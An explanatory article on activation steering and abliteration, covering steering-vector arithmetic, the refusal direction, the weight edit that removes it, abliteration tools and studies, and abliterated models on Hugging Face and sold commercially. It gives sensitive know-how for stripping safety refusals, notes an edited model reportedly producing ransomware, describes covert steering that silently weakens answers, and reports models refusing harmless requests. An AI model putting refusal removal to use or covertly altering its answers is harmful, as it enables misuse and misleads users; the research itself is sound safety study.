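# Activation steering as a tool for censorship, persuasion and hidden changes to AI behaviour

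## What is activation steering?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. To steer a model, someone finds a direction in these numbers that is associated with a behaviour, such as flattery or refusing a request, and shifts the numbers in that direction or the opposite one. This doesn't require retraining the model or rewording the prompt. Researchers developed the basic methods in 2023, partly to study how models work and partly to make them more truthful and less harmful. The same methods can also make a model less truthful or make it say less about a subject, and the user may see no sign of the change.

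### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. After the last layer it converts the final list into a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

The list at a given layer, for a given piece of text, is an activation. Activations differ from weights, the parameters that a model acquires in training and that stay the same whatever the user types. A layer does not replace the list it receives; it computes an adjustment and adds it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

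x̃ = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes each position separately. The running sum x is called the residual stream. Later layers work from this sum, so anything added to it at one layer can affect all later ones. This makes it a convenient place to intervene.

A list of numbers also defines a point in a space, and that space has directions. Many researchers think that models represent concepts as directions, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. The classic example comes from older word models, where the step from "queen" to "king" roughly equals the step from "woman" to "man". The hypothesis may not hold for every concept or model, but in *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue that steering needs only a weaker condition,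 an approximately linear structure stable enough to manipulate.

### Finding a steering vector

The direction that someone adds, subtracts or removes is the steering vector. The commonest way to find one is difference in means. Run the model on a set of prompts that show a behaviour and on a contrasting set that do not, record the activations at the same layer, average each set, and subtract:

r = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it)

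Features that the two sets share, such as grammar, length or subject, tend to cancel, leaving the difference the researcher wanted. Closely matched sets give a cleaner result, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, ran each multiple-choice question twice with a different answer letter at the end, making the two versions differ by a single token. Arditi and colleagues computed many candidate vectors, from different layers and positions, and kept the one that changed the target behaviour most effectively while least disturbing the model's other behaviour. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the technique as widely used.

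Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few "features" from a very large set. Each feature has its own direction, and researchers work out what it represents by looking at the text that activates it. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extracted such features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model made by Anthropic. Researchers steer with a feature by holding it at a chosen strength. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) describes a version in which that strength is a multiple of the feature's highest value in the training data, and the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to capture stays unchanged.

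Difference in means produces one vector for a chosen behaviour, while an autoencoder produces many features before anyone chooses a behaviour to target. Those features do not necessarily steer better. Ostermann and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison in which autoencoder features steered less well than difference in means, and another 2025 paper that reduced the problem by choosing features more carefully. Researchers were still working on how to choose features in November 2026, when *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) proposed selecting them using statistics on which ones activate.

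### Adding, subtracting and removing

Let h be an activation, v a steering vector scaled to length 1, and α a positive number that sets the strength. There are three basic operations:

- Adding: h′ = h + αv
- Subtracting: h′ = h − αv
- Removing, or directional ablation: h′ = h − (v·h)v

The product v·h is the component of h along v, or how far the activation already points in that direction. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) gives the same operations for a vector of any length. The removal formula then also divides by the square of that length.

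Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses three to show the arithmetic. If h = (2, 1, 3) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the component of h along v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2.

| Operation | New activation | Component along v |
|---|---|---|
| No change | (2, 1, 3) | 2 |
| Add 2v | (3.2, 2.6, 3) | 4 |
| Subtract 4v | (−0.4, −2.2, 3) | −2 |
| Remove the component | (0.8, −0.6, 3) | 0 |

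The last entry does not change, because v is zero there. If v stands for flattery, adding 2v doubles the flattery component, and subtracting 4v makes it negative. Adding 4v instead would raise the component to 6. With the same vector and multiplier, the sign alone determines whether steering strengthens the behaviour or suppresses it.

Removal requires no choice of sign or strength. It sets the component to zero whatever its starting value, whereas subtraction takes away a fixed amount. For example, subtracting 4v from an activation with a component of 6 would leave 2. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount takes no account of how much of the behaviour is already present, so the same setting can have different results in different contexts. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes this as a main weakness of the method.

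Panickssery and colleagues added and subtracted a sycophancy vector in Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, when a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal. The model called it a great idea when the vector was added and declined to recommend the diet when it was subtracted. The researchers also used multiple-choice tests to measure the probability that the model would choose the answer matching a behaviour. For refusal in the 13-billion-parameter model, the average was 0.78 without steering, 0.86 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted. Behaviour usually shifts in the intended direction, but not always. For sycophancy, subtracting the vector lowered the average from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it also lowered the average slightly, to 0.60.

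### Where the method came from

Most of the models tested in the founding papers are small and old by the standards of 2026. The idea predates these papers, as researchers working on image generators had already found that moving along one direction could make a face smile. In 2017, others found a single unit in a text model whose value controlled whether the output sounded positive or negative.

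Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced activation addition, which needs only one pair of prompts. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the resulting vector while the model was completing other text. The model then continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of affection. A vector for weddings made GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019, write about weddings more than 90% of the time, against about 2% without it. Results on harder tests were mixed. The "Love" minus "Hate" vector cut a toxicity score from 0.127 to 0.101, but a rival method reached 0.090, and on text from an abusive internet forum a measure of clumsy wording rose from 19.3 to 48.0.

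Zou and colleagues proposed representation engineering in the same year. This wider programme covered reading a model's internal state as well as controlling it, and they tested it on concepts including honesty, emotion and power-seeking. One of their methods raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points. In December 2023, Panickssery and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition, which uses hundreds of pairs of prompts instead of one to average out much of the noise. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) still begins its account of the field with these three lines of work.

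### How steering compares with prompting and fine-tuning

Operators have two older ways to change a model's behaviour. Prompting changes the text the model receives, often through a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the operator places before the user's words. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights through further training. Ostermann and colleagues compare the weights to a landscape, where fine-tuning reshapes the land, prompting changes where a path across it begins, and steering deflects the path along the way.

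Prompting is the easiest method, since anyone who can write an instruction can do it, although the instruction takes up room in the model's input. Fine-tuning takes the most computation. In experiments by Panickssery and colleagues, fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model took ten minutes on two graphics processors, while making a steering vector took less than five minutes on one. Both times are short because the model is small. Making a steering vector is faster because it only requires running the model forwards, without the backward calculations used in training.

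*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared steering with prompting at three levels of detail and found that prompting gave better control overall. Steering matched or beat prompting only at the coarsest level, and it fell further behind as the target grew more specific. Newer methods have closed some of the gap. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats prompting as a kind of steering and imitates it by varying the steering strength from token to token. This method compared well with prompting on a general steering benchmark and on adopting personas, but prompting did better on complex instructions. Someone who wants a detailed change in behaviour and does not mind having the instructions written in a prompt therefore has little reason to use steering.

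Steering at run time can be harder to detect than a system prompt or fine-tuning. A system prompt can leak, or a user can get it by asking. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which anyone with both versions of the file can compare. Steering at run time adds no words to the input and leaves the weights unchanged, and an operator can switch it on for one question and off for the next. Ostermann and colleagues list this as a risk because it makes it harder to tell what caused an answer and who is responsible for it.

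Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a single account of prompting and steering. They treat a model as if it held a degree of belief in a concept, such as a persona it might adopt, and they measure that belief by how often its answers match. Examples in the prompt act as evidence for the concept. Steering shifts the prior, the degree of belief before any evidence comes in. Their equation is

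log-odds of the concept = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where the log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p, m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and b is the starting point. The remaining letters are constants fitted to the data, and α here has nothing to do with the steering strength above. The two influences simply add up. For Llama 3.1 8B, the model's actual probabilities and the equation's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98, averaged over five personas.

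The older figures from Panickssery and colleagues allow a rough check of the rule that the gains from prompting and steering add in log-odds. On corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), Llama 2 13B scored 0.57 without intervention, 0.79 with a favourable system prompt and 0.83 with the steering vector. Adding the two gains in log-odds predicts 0.93 for the combination, which matches the measured value. For hallucination (inventing false facts), the same method predicts 0.77 but the measured value was 0.87, so the rule is a good approximation at best.

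Because the effects add in log-odds, a push of 2 units raises a probability of 5% to 28%, and a second push of the same size raises it to 74%. A modest amount of steering can therefore have no visible effect by itself but bring a model close to the point where an ordinary prompt changes its behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues also found that the equation broke down at very high steering strengths, and that steering had no clear effect in some models, including Microsoft's phi-4-mini-instruct.

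### Who is able to steer

Steering requires the ability to change a model's internal computation as it runs. Anyone with the model's weights and the hardware to run it can do this, and the weights of open-weight models are publicly available. They can also write some of these changes permanently into the weights and share the altered file.

The operator of a hosted model can also steer it for everyone who uses the service. Ordinary users can write prompts, and some services let them fine-tune the model, but they can steer it only if the operator offers a control for it. Steering requires recording and changing activations while the model runs, and *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* points out that sending and receiving text does not give enough access to do this.

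For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which it had turned up one feature, for the Golden Gate Bridge. Everyone who tried it knew about the change. When asked how to spend ten dollars, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* stresses that this was a change to the model's internal activations, not a system prompt or fine-tuning.

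Two years later, in June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with hidden safeguards against requests for help in building the most advanced language models. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original system card, the safety document published with the model. It said the safeguards would "not be visible to the user" and would work through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A user could therefore receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Researchers protested, and within about a day Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguards visible. According to Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), the first version "involved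 runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", and the replacement passes such requests to a less capable model. The original wording does not specify which method applied to which requests, so it is unknown how much steering vectors were used. It does show that a leading AI company was prepared to use them on paying customers without notifying them.

### Dual use

A technology is dual-use when the same knowledge or tool serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Activation steering is dual-use because adding and subtracting the same vector can have opposite effects, so someone who builds a vector to reduce a harmful behaviour can also use it to increase that behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues built a vector for hallucination. Subtracting it from Llama 2 13B's activations lowered the average probability of the hallucinated answer from 0.54 to 0.42, and adding it raised the probability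 to 0.78. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in 13 open-weight chat models. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model stop refusing harmful ones.

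## How does removing one direction stop a model from refusing?

Developers teach a chat model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that erasing a single direction removed most of this refusal behaviour. Refusal could instead have been spread through the model and hard to remove, since the training adjusts many weights and the requests cover subjects as different as malware and blackmail. Panickssery and colleagues had already built a refusal vector for Llama 2, which worked on multiple-choice questions but not on longer answers. Abliteration and the current meaning of "refusal direction" both come from the 2024 paper.

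### The 2024 experiment

The 13 models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers took the difference in means between activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They did this at every layer for each of the few token positions between the end of the user's instruction and the start of the reply, which gave one candidate direction per layer and position.

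The researchers tested the candidate directions on new instructions and chose the one whose removal reduced refusals the most. Adding that direction also had to cause refusals, and removing it had to leave the output on harmless requests almost unchanged. They excluded candidates from layers close to the model's output, because removing one of those might only stop the model from producing a particular word, such as the "I" that opens many refusals.

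The researchers removed the direction at every layer and every token, then gave the models 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. They searched the answers for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", and had a separate classifier judge whether each answer was safe. For Llama 3 8B, the share of answers containing a stock refusal fell from 95% to 1%, and the share judged safe fell from 97% to 15%. The 1% and 15% figures differ partly because some answers were neither refusals nor harmful.

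In a test on 100 harmless requests, adding the direction caused refusals. Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is necessary for refusal, since removing it stops refusals, and sufficient, since adding it causes them.

On a second benchmark of 159 harmful requests, the edit raised the success rate for Qwen 7B from 7% to 79%. Llama 2 7B went from 0% to only 23% with its default system prompt, which tells it to avoid harmful content, but reached 80% without that prompt. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the system prompt, so the 80% figure better reflects what the edit makes possible. Giving the Llama 2 prompt to two of the Qwen models made little difference, and the researchers could not fully explain why the prompt affects the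 two families differently.

Two further findings suggest that the direction is more than a by-product of steering. In Qwen 1.8B, appending a string of nonsense text that gets round refusals also suppressed the refusal direction. In four base models, which have had no chat or refusal training, harmful requests already produced activations that pointed along the direction. Refusal training seems to have used a distinction that the models had already learned.

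### Writing the change into the weights

Removing a direction at run time means intervening in every calculation the model makes. Editing the weights once has the same effect, because everything in the residual stream comes from a small set of matrices: the matrix that turns tokens into their first lists of numbers, and the output matrices of the attention and MLP steps in each layer.

Let W be one of these matrices, t its input, x the residual stream just before W adds to it, and v the refusal direction scaled to length 1. The expression vvᵀx is another way to write (v·x)v, the part of x that lies along v. After the addition the stream is x + Wt, and removing the part along v gives

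x + Wt − vvᵀ(x + Wt) = (x − vvᵀx) + (W − vvᵀW)t

If every earlier matrix has had the same edit, x has no part along v, so vvᵀx is zero and the result is

x + W′t, where W′ = W − vvᵀW

Replacing W with W′ therefore produces the same activation as removal at run time. The new matrix cannot write along v whatever its input, because vᵀv = 1:

vᵀW′ = vᵀW − (vᵀv)vᵀW = 0

The edit requires a set of harmful and harmless requests, but no examples of harmful answers and no further training. Arditi and colleagues estimate that the computing costs less than $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model. The result is an ordinary model file that runs in ordinary software, with the refusal direction already removed for everyone who downloads it.

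The derivation assumes that the output of W goes straight into the residual stream. But some models, including Gemma 2, Gemma 4 and the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, first multiply each entry of the output by its own factor. This rescaling can give a list a component along v that it didn't have before. For example, doubling the first entry of (0.8, −0.6, 3) raises its component along (0.6, 0.8, 0) from 0 to 0.48. Young (2026) points out in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that the rescaling lets part of the refusal direction back into the stream, so the edit is incomplete.

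### One direction or several?

The title of the 2024 paper says that a single direction mediates refusal, but later researchers have disputed that there is only one. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for refusal directions by starting from a random direction, rather than averaging activations. They adjusted it step by step until removing it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it barely changed the model's answers to harmless requests.

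They then searched for whole families of such directions. A family consists of every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with each λ zero or more and at least one above zero

where the b's are directions at right angles to one another. Geometrically this is a cone, and every direction inside it should work as a refusal direction. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As they added dimensions, more of the directions in a cone worked poorly, especially in smaller models.

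Directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction weakened another at right angles to it. They therefore used a stricter test, which counts two directions as independent only if removing either one leaves the other as present in the activations as before, at every layer. Several directions passed. Removing any one of them stopped some refusals, although removing those found later in the search stopped fewer. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together worked better than removing the difference-in-means direction.

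These results contradict the idea that refusal has only one direction, but they are compatible with the 2024 experiments. Refusal may depend on several components, and removing any one of them may be enough to stop it. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) proposes another shape, a region of activation space containing many closely related directions, and argues that searching only for directions at right angles to each other splits such a region into artificial parts.

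Models also decline requests for reasons other than safety, such as when a request is too vague or asks for something the model cannot do. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. The directions differed clearly. In Gemma 2 9B, their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles) was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and some pairs were close to 0.

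Yet at high strength, adding nearly any of the 11 directions made the models refuse almost every request, harmful or harmless. The wording of the refusals depended on the direction. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals stressing that the model was not human, while the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. The likely reason, based on analysis with a sparse autoencoder, is that the 11 kinds of refusal share a core set of features and each adds some of its own.

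The same paper is less clear about removal, giving two accounts that are hard to reconcile. According to its text, removing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, but refusal rates on the other kinds of request were still roughly 30% to 50%. In its pooled results, removing that direction turned only 2% to 14% of refusals into answers, depending on the model. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned 70% to 87% of refusals into answers, so the examples that go into the average matter a good deal.

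Arditi and colleagues said they did not know what their "refusal direction" represents, and that it might stand for harm or danger instead. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises evidence from Zhao and colleagues (2025) that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Zhao's group found a harmfulness direction in the activations at the user's instruction and a refusal direction just after it, and showed that changing each had different effects. A model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak, a technique for getting round its safety training, has stopped it from refusing. On this account, removing the refusal direction stops the model from refusing harmful requests but not from representing them as harmful.

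Why should so varied a behaviour depend so heavily on one direction? Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, suggests that the cause is repetition in the training data. Training on a refusal that starts with "I'm sorry" pushes the model's final activation towards the vector for that first token. If every refusal starts the same way, every example pushes in roughly the same direction. Labunets measures the spread with the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that a set of vectors occupies. For the first tokens that the model learns to produce, it has a simple form:

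stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the commonest first token)

The value is 1 if all refusals begin alike and 4 if four openings are equally common. Labunets found evidence that more varied openings spread refusal over more directions and made it harder to remove, but tested this in only one small model, a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2. If the finding holds more widely, training models to vary how they begin refusals might make refusal harder to remove. The finding is compatible with the traces that Arditi and colleagues saw in base models if models learn to distinguish harmful from harmless requests during pretraining, and refusal training then ties that distinction to a narrow set of responses.

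The evidence still supports a weaker form of the original claim, that in many models one direction dominates and changing it is enough to switch most safety refusals off or on. Young's review of the field cites two further papers that support this. Wang and colleagues (2026) found that researchers can steer safety refusals along one dimension, and Pan and colleagues (2025) found one dominant direction in Llama 3 8B, along with smaller ones, such as a direction for role-play, that adjust its effect. The evidence no longer supports the stronger claims that this direction is the whole mechanism or that simple averaging will find an effective direction in every model.

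### What the edit costs and what it leaves behind

In the 2024 experiments, the edited models did about as well as the originals on most standard tests. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 79.9% before the edit. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it scored 90.8%, compared with 91.2% before. Qwen 7B had the largest drop on these tests, from 48.1% to 41.8% on GSM8K.

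The exception was TruthfulQA, on which all 13 models did worse, by between 1.0 and 5.9 percentage points. Many of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, where the right answer is often to reject the premise. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B replied that there was no conclusive evidence that UFOs are alien ships. The edited version called it "the eternal question" and listed reasons why governments might keep the truth quiet. Part of the loss in accuracy came from removing an imprecise direction, since using directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found by step-by-step adjustment reduced the loss by 40% on average.

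Removing the direction also did less damage than subtracting it. Arditi and colleagues measured how well each altered version of Llama 3 8B predicted the original model's answers to harmless requests, using a score on which lower is better. Removal raised the original model's score from 0.195 to 0.213, while subtraction raised it to 0.441. The activations for harmless requests contain little of the refusal direction, so removing it hardly changes them, but subtracting it pushes them to values the model does not normally produce.

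Later comparisons show that how much ability a model loses depends on the tool used to remove refusal. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) tested four publicly available tools and measured lost ability for three of them on three models. General knowledge and common sense barely changed, but maths was more easily damaged. Scores on GSM8K, a maths test, fell by an average of 7.8 points with a tool that searches automatically for the best edit, and by 0.3 points or less with two simpler tools. Most of the 7.8-point average came from one model, Yi-1.5-9B, which dropped from 70.9% to 52.1% with the automatic tool but scored 72.4% with one of the simpler ones. The loss is therefore very unlikely to be an unavoidable result of removing refusal, although each result comes from a single run.

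Young's larger 2026 study tested five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer model, and used an automatic judge to count how many of 972 harmful requests each model still refused. The methods included plain difference in means, refined versions that remove one or several directions, and arbitrary-rank ablation, which adjusts the model's matrices until their outputs for harmful requests resemble their outputs for harmless ones, without looking for a direction.

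| Model | Refusals before editing | After difference in means | Lowest of the methods tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.8% | 47.4% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 74.3% | 14.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 73.8% | 26.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.3% | 90.1% | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 83.2% | 33.5% | 3.6% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 84.1% | 68.3% | 10.8% |
| Mistral Small 2409 | 55.7% | 32.8% | 3.7% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.6% | 28.5% | 4.0% |
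| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 20.6% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.5% | 54.6% | 18.0% |

Plain difference in means left far more refusals in Young's tests than in 2024. The figures are not directly comparable, because Young used different requests, edited fewer matrices and accepted only edits that barely changed the model's output on harmless requests. The method failed completely on Gemma 4, but another method cut that model's refusals to 0.6%. A tester who tried only difference in means would have concluded that refusal was hard to remove from the model.

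The figures are also relevant to the dispute over one direction or several. In seven of the ten models, a refined method that removes one direction left fewer refusals than a method that removes four. Young's version of the four-direction method differs from the published one and may understate how well it works, but removing more directions does not guarantee fewer refusals.

The developer of arbitrary-rank ablation reported that newer models increasingly resist the removal of directions. Young found good support for this only in the OLMo pair, where the newer model kept 37 points more refusals on average after direction-based edits. In the Mistral pair, the newer model kept no more than the older one. Chance strongly affects such comparisons. When Young repeated the edits on the two smallest models with a different random starting point, the refusal rate changed by a median of 9 points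 and in one case by 25. A determined person can also remove more refusals than the table suggests. Edited versions of Qwen3.8-27B and Olmo 3.1 that other people had already published refused only 1.4% and 0.7% of the requests.

Most edited models kept their abilities. In 42 of them, the average score on five tests of knowledge, maths, programming and following instructions changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. Refusals of harmless requests fell significantly in 41 of the 42, which many users of such models want. But an edit can do serious damage that a quick check doesn't detect. When Young corrected for the rescaling step in Gemma 4, the refined method left fewer refusals, but the model's average score fell by 21 points and its score on one programming test fell by 53. This edit had stayed within the limit on changes to harmless output, which was measured only on the first token of each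 answer.

These refusal rates depend on how researchers count refusals. Edited models often keep their warnings and disclaimers while answering the question, so a search for stock phrases can count an answer as a refusal. In one check in Young's 2025 comparison, the share of harmful requests answered was 72% according to the phrase search and 96% according to a trained classifier. In the 2026 study, the phrase search and the automatic judge agreed well on unedited models but much less on edited ones, and no human checked which was right. An answer that is not a refusal also may not be harmful. A second classifier rated about three quarters of the non-refusals from the larger edited models as harmful.

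### Why the edited model knows no more than before

The edit replaces the matrix W with W′, which is W with one direction removed from its outputs. That direction comes from the model's own activations, and the model isn't trained on any new text about chemistry, computer security or anything else. A model that lacked the facts to answer a question correctly before the edit therefore still lacks them, although it may now attempt an answer where it once refused.

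Some of the answers that Arditi and colleagues collected from edited models didn't refuse the request but didn't fulfil it either. An edited Gemma 7B answered a request for bomb-making instructions with something close to a recipe for a fizzing bath product, and the classifier marked it safe. When told to provide irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, an edited Llama 3 70B offered to help and then explained that there is none.

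Young cites a test in which removing one direction raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another study Young cites, edited coding models agreed to insert security flaws into software, but their success rate depended on the model's size.

The edit gives users access to knowledge that the model already had but refused to provide, so the danger depends on how much the model has learned. Arditi and colleagues thought the risk of misuse from 2024 models was probably fairly low but could become significant as models grew more capable.

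## Who shares models with their refusals removed, and what has followed?

Arditi and colleagues, who wanted to learn how refusal works, first described the refusal direction in a blog post. Within months, hobbyists were using it to publish models that rarely refuse. Labonne's *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* (June 2024), a guide with working code, helped spread the name "abliteration", a blend of "ablation" and "obliterate". Labonne called refusals "crucial for preventing misuse" but objected that they made the new Llama 3 models less flexible.

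Following the guide still took some programming. Heretic, a free tool by the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, automates the work. It tries many versions of the edit and looks for one that removes most refusals while barely changing the model's other answers. Weidmann calls what it removes "censorship". Many users of edited models don't need the tool, because someone else has already made the edit and uploaded the result.

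People who remove a model's refusals usually upload the result to Hugging Face, where anyone can share models. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the AI publication Transformer, that the site hosted more than 6,500 models labelled "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026. The number is only a rough guide to how common abliteration is, because uploaders choose the labels themselves and some make "uncensored" models by fine-tuning, without looking for a refusal direction. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 of the site's public model repositories, so the labelled models make up about one in 500.

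### What Hugging Face allows

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It is unclear whether an abliterated model breaks this rule, because the person who removed the refusals may have had another purpose, and security testers and criminals can use the same file.

In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down an edited version of GLM-5.3, a new Chinese model with strong hacking abilities. The developer who uploaded it had included "abliterated for offensive cyber" in its name. Stokel-Walker found that other edited models from the same developer were still there in November. One was another abliterated GLM-5.3, which users can download after accepting some conditions. The developer says it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. A second developer's version was also still available, although it is described as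 "built for offensive cybersecurity" and its creators say it produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

If the name was the reason, developers can easily get round the rule by uploading the same weights under a milder name. A ban based on hacking ability would also cover the original GLM-5.3, because removing refusals doesn't add any such ability.

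Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves. But he thinks offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed is different, and calls such models "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Weidmann answers that abliteration "turns a model into an answering machine" and does nothing else.

Arditi, whose research made the practice possible, told Stokel-Walker "I honestly feel a bit torn". Arditi wants a middle course between models that only their developers control and models with almost no restrictions, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the Transformer report. Under this approach, researchers would look for ways to let people customise a model without removing all its safeguards.

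### A company that sells an unrestricted model

GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, and Vonk (2026) notes in *Open weights, no brakes* that it needs data-centre hardware. Abliteration, a start-up founded in Palo Alto in 2025, runs edited models itself and sells access over the internet, so its customers don't need the hardware to run them.

Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, released the weights of its GLM-5.3 model at the end of August 2026. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it used the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and resell them. The company Abliteration launched its version within days, on 31 August. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that Abliteration used "orthogonalization", another name for the weight edit behind abliteration. The company says the model's reasoning and coding abilities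 "carry over unchanged", which Young's tests make plausible but not certain.

The company's website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, addresses several kinds of customer:

- red teams, who attack a system with its owner's permission in order to test it
- trust and safety teams, who deal with abuse on online services
- people who generate artificial training data
- machine-learning researchers
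- defence and government contractors

A spokesperson told Wright that Abliteration's models will not produce text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm. The models cannot make images or video. For everything else, the company offers a filter with the slogan "Unrestricted. Not ungoverned." Customers write the rules by which the filter allows, refuses, rewrites, redacts or escalates each request. This helps a business control what its staff or products do with the model, but it is much less useful against a customer who means harm, because that customer writes the rules.

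Wright called it reckless to deal with excessive refusals by removing safeguards altogether. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcaster, described the launch as a "nightmare scenario" and predicted a grey market in jailbroken versions of mainstream models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, was alarmed that US companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

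Abliteration still launched a cheaper model in October, the same week that researchers disclosed two major flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about seven in ten websites. Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*, called this the worst possible time because website owners were rushing to fix their systems before hackers could break in.

### Legitimate uses

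People who use abliterated models have good reason to complain that other models refuse too much. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, many users objected that it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology. Young's tests showed that removing refusals helps with this problem.

When AI agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026, a commercial model refused to help with the defence. The company turned to GLM-5.2, Z.ai's previous open-weight model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). This is a better argument for open-weight models than for removing a model's refusals, because GLM-5.2 is an ordinary release with its safety training in place.

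Security testers have a stronger case for edited models. They often need to write a working attack to find out whether a system can withstand it, and a model that refuses to write attacks can't help them. Woodward worries about how freely people share these models but agrees that they are effective tools for professionals who investigate security flaws. Trust and safety teams have a similar problem, because they need examples of abuse to train filters that detect it. Researchers also remove refusals to find out what a malicious user could do with a model, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3.

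Weidmann says that most of the demand comes from research, but Weidmann makes one of the tools, and download counts don't show what people do with a model. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks. Flick also points out that developers lose control of a model once they release it, so they can't take it back.

### GLM-5.3 as a test case

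GLM-5.3 is a good test of whether the risk is still as low as Arditi and colleagues thought in 2024, because Z.ai trained it specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that when Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026, the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards.

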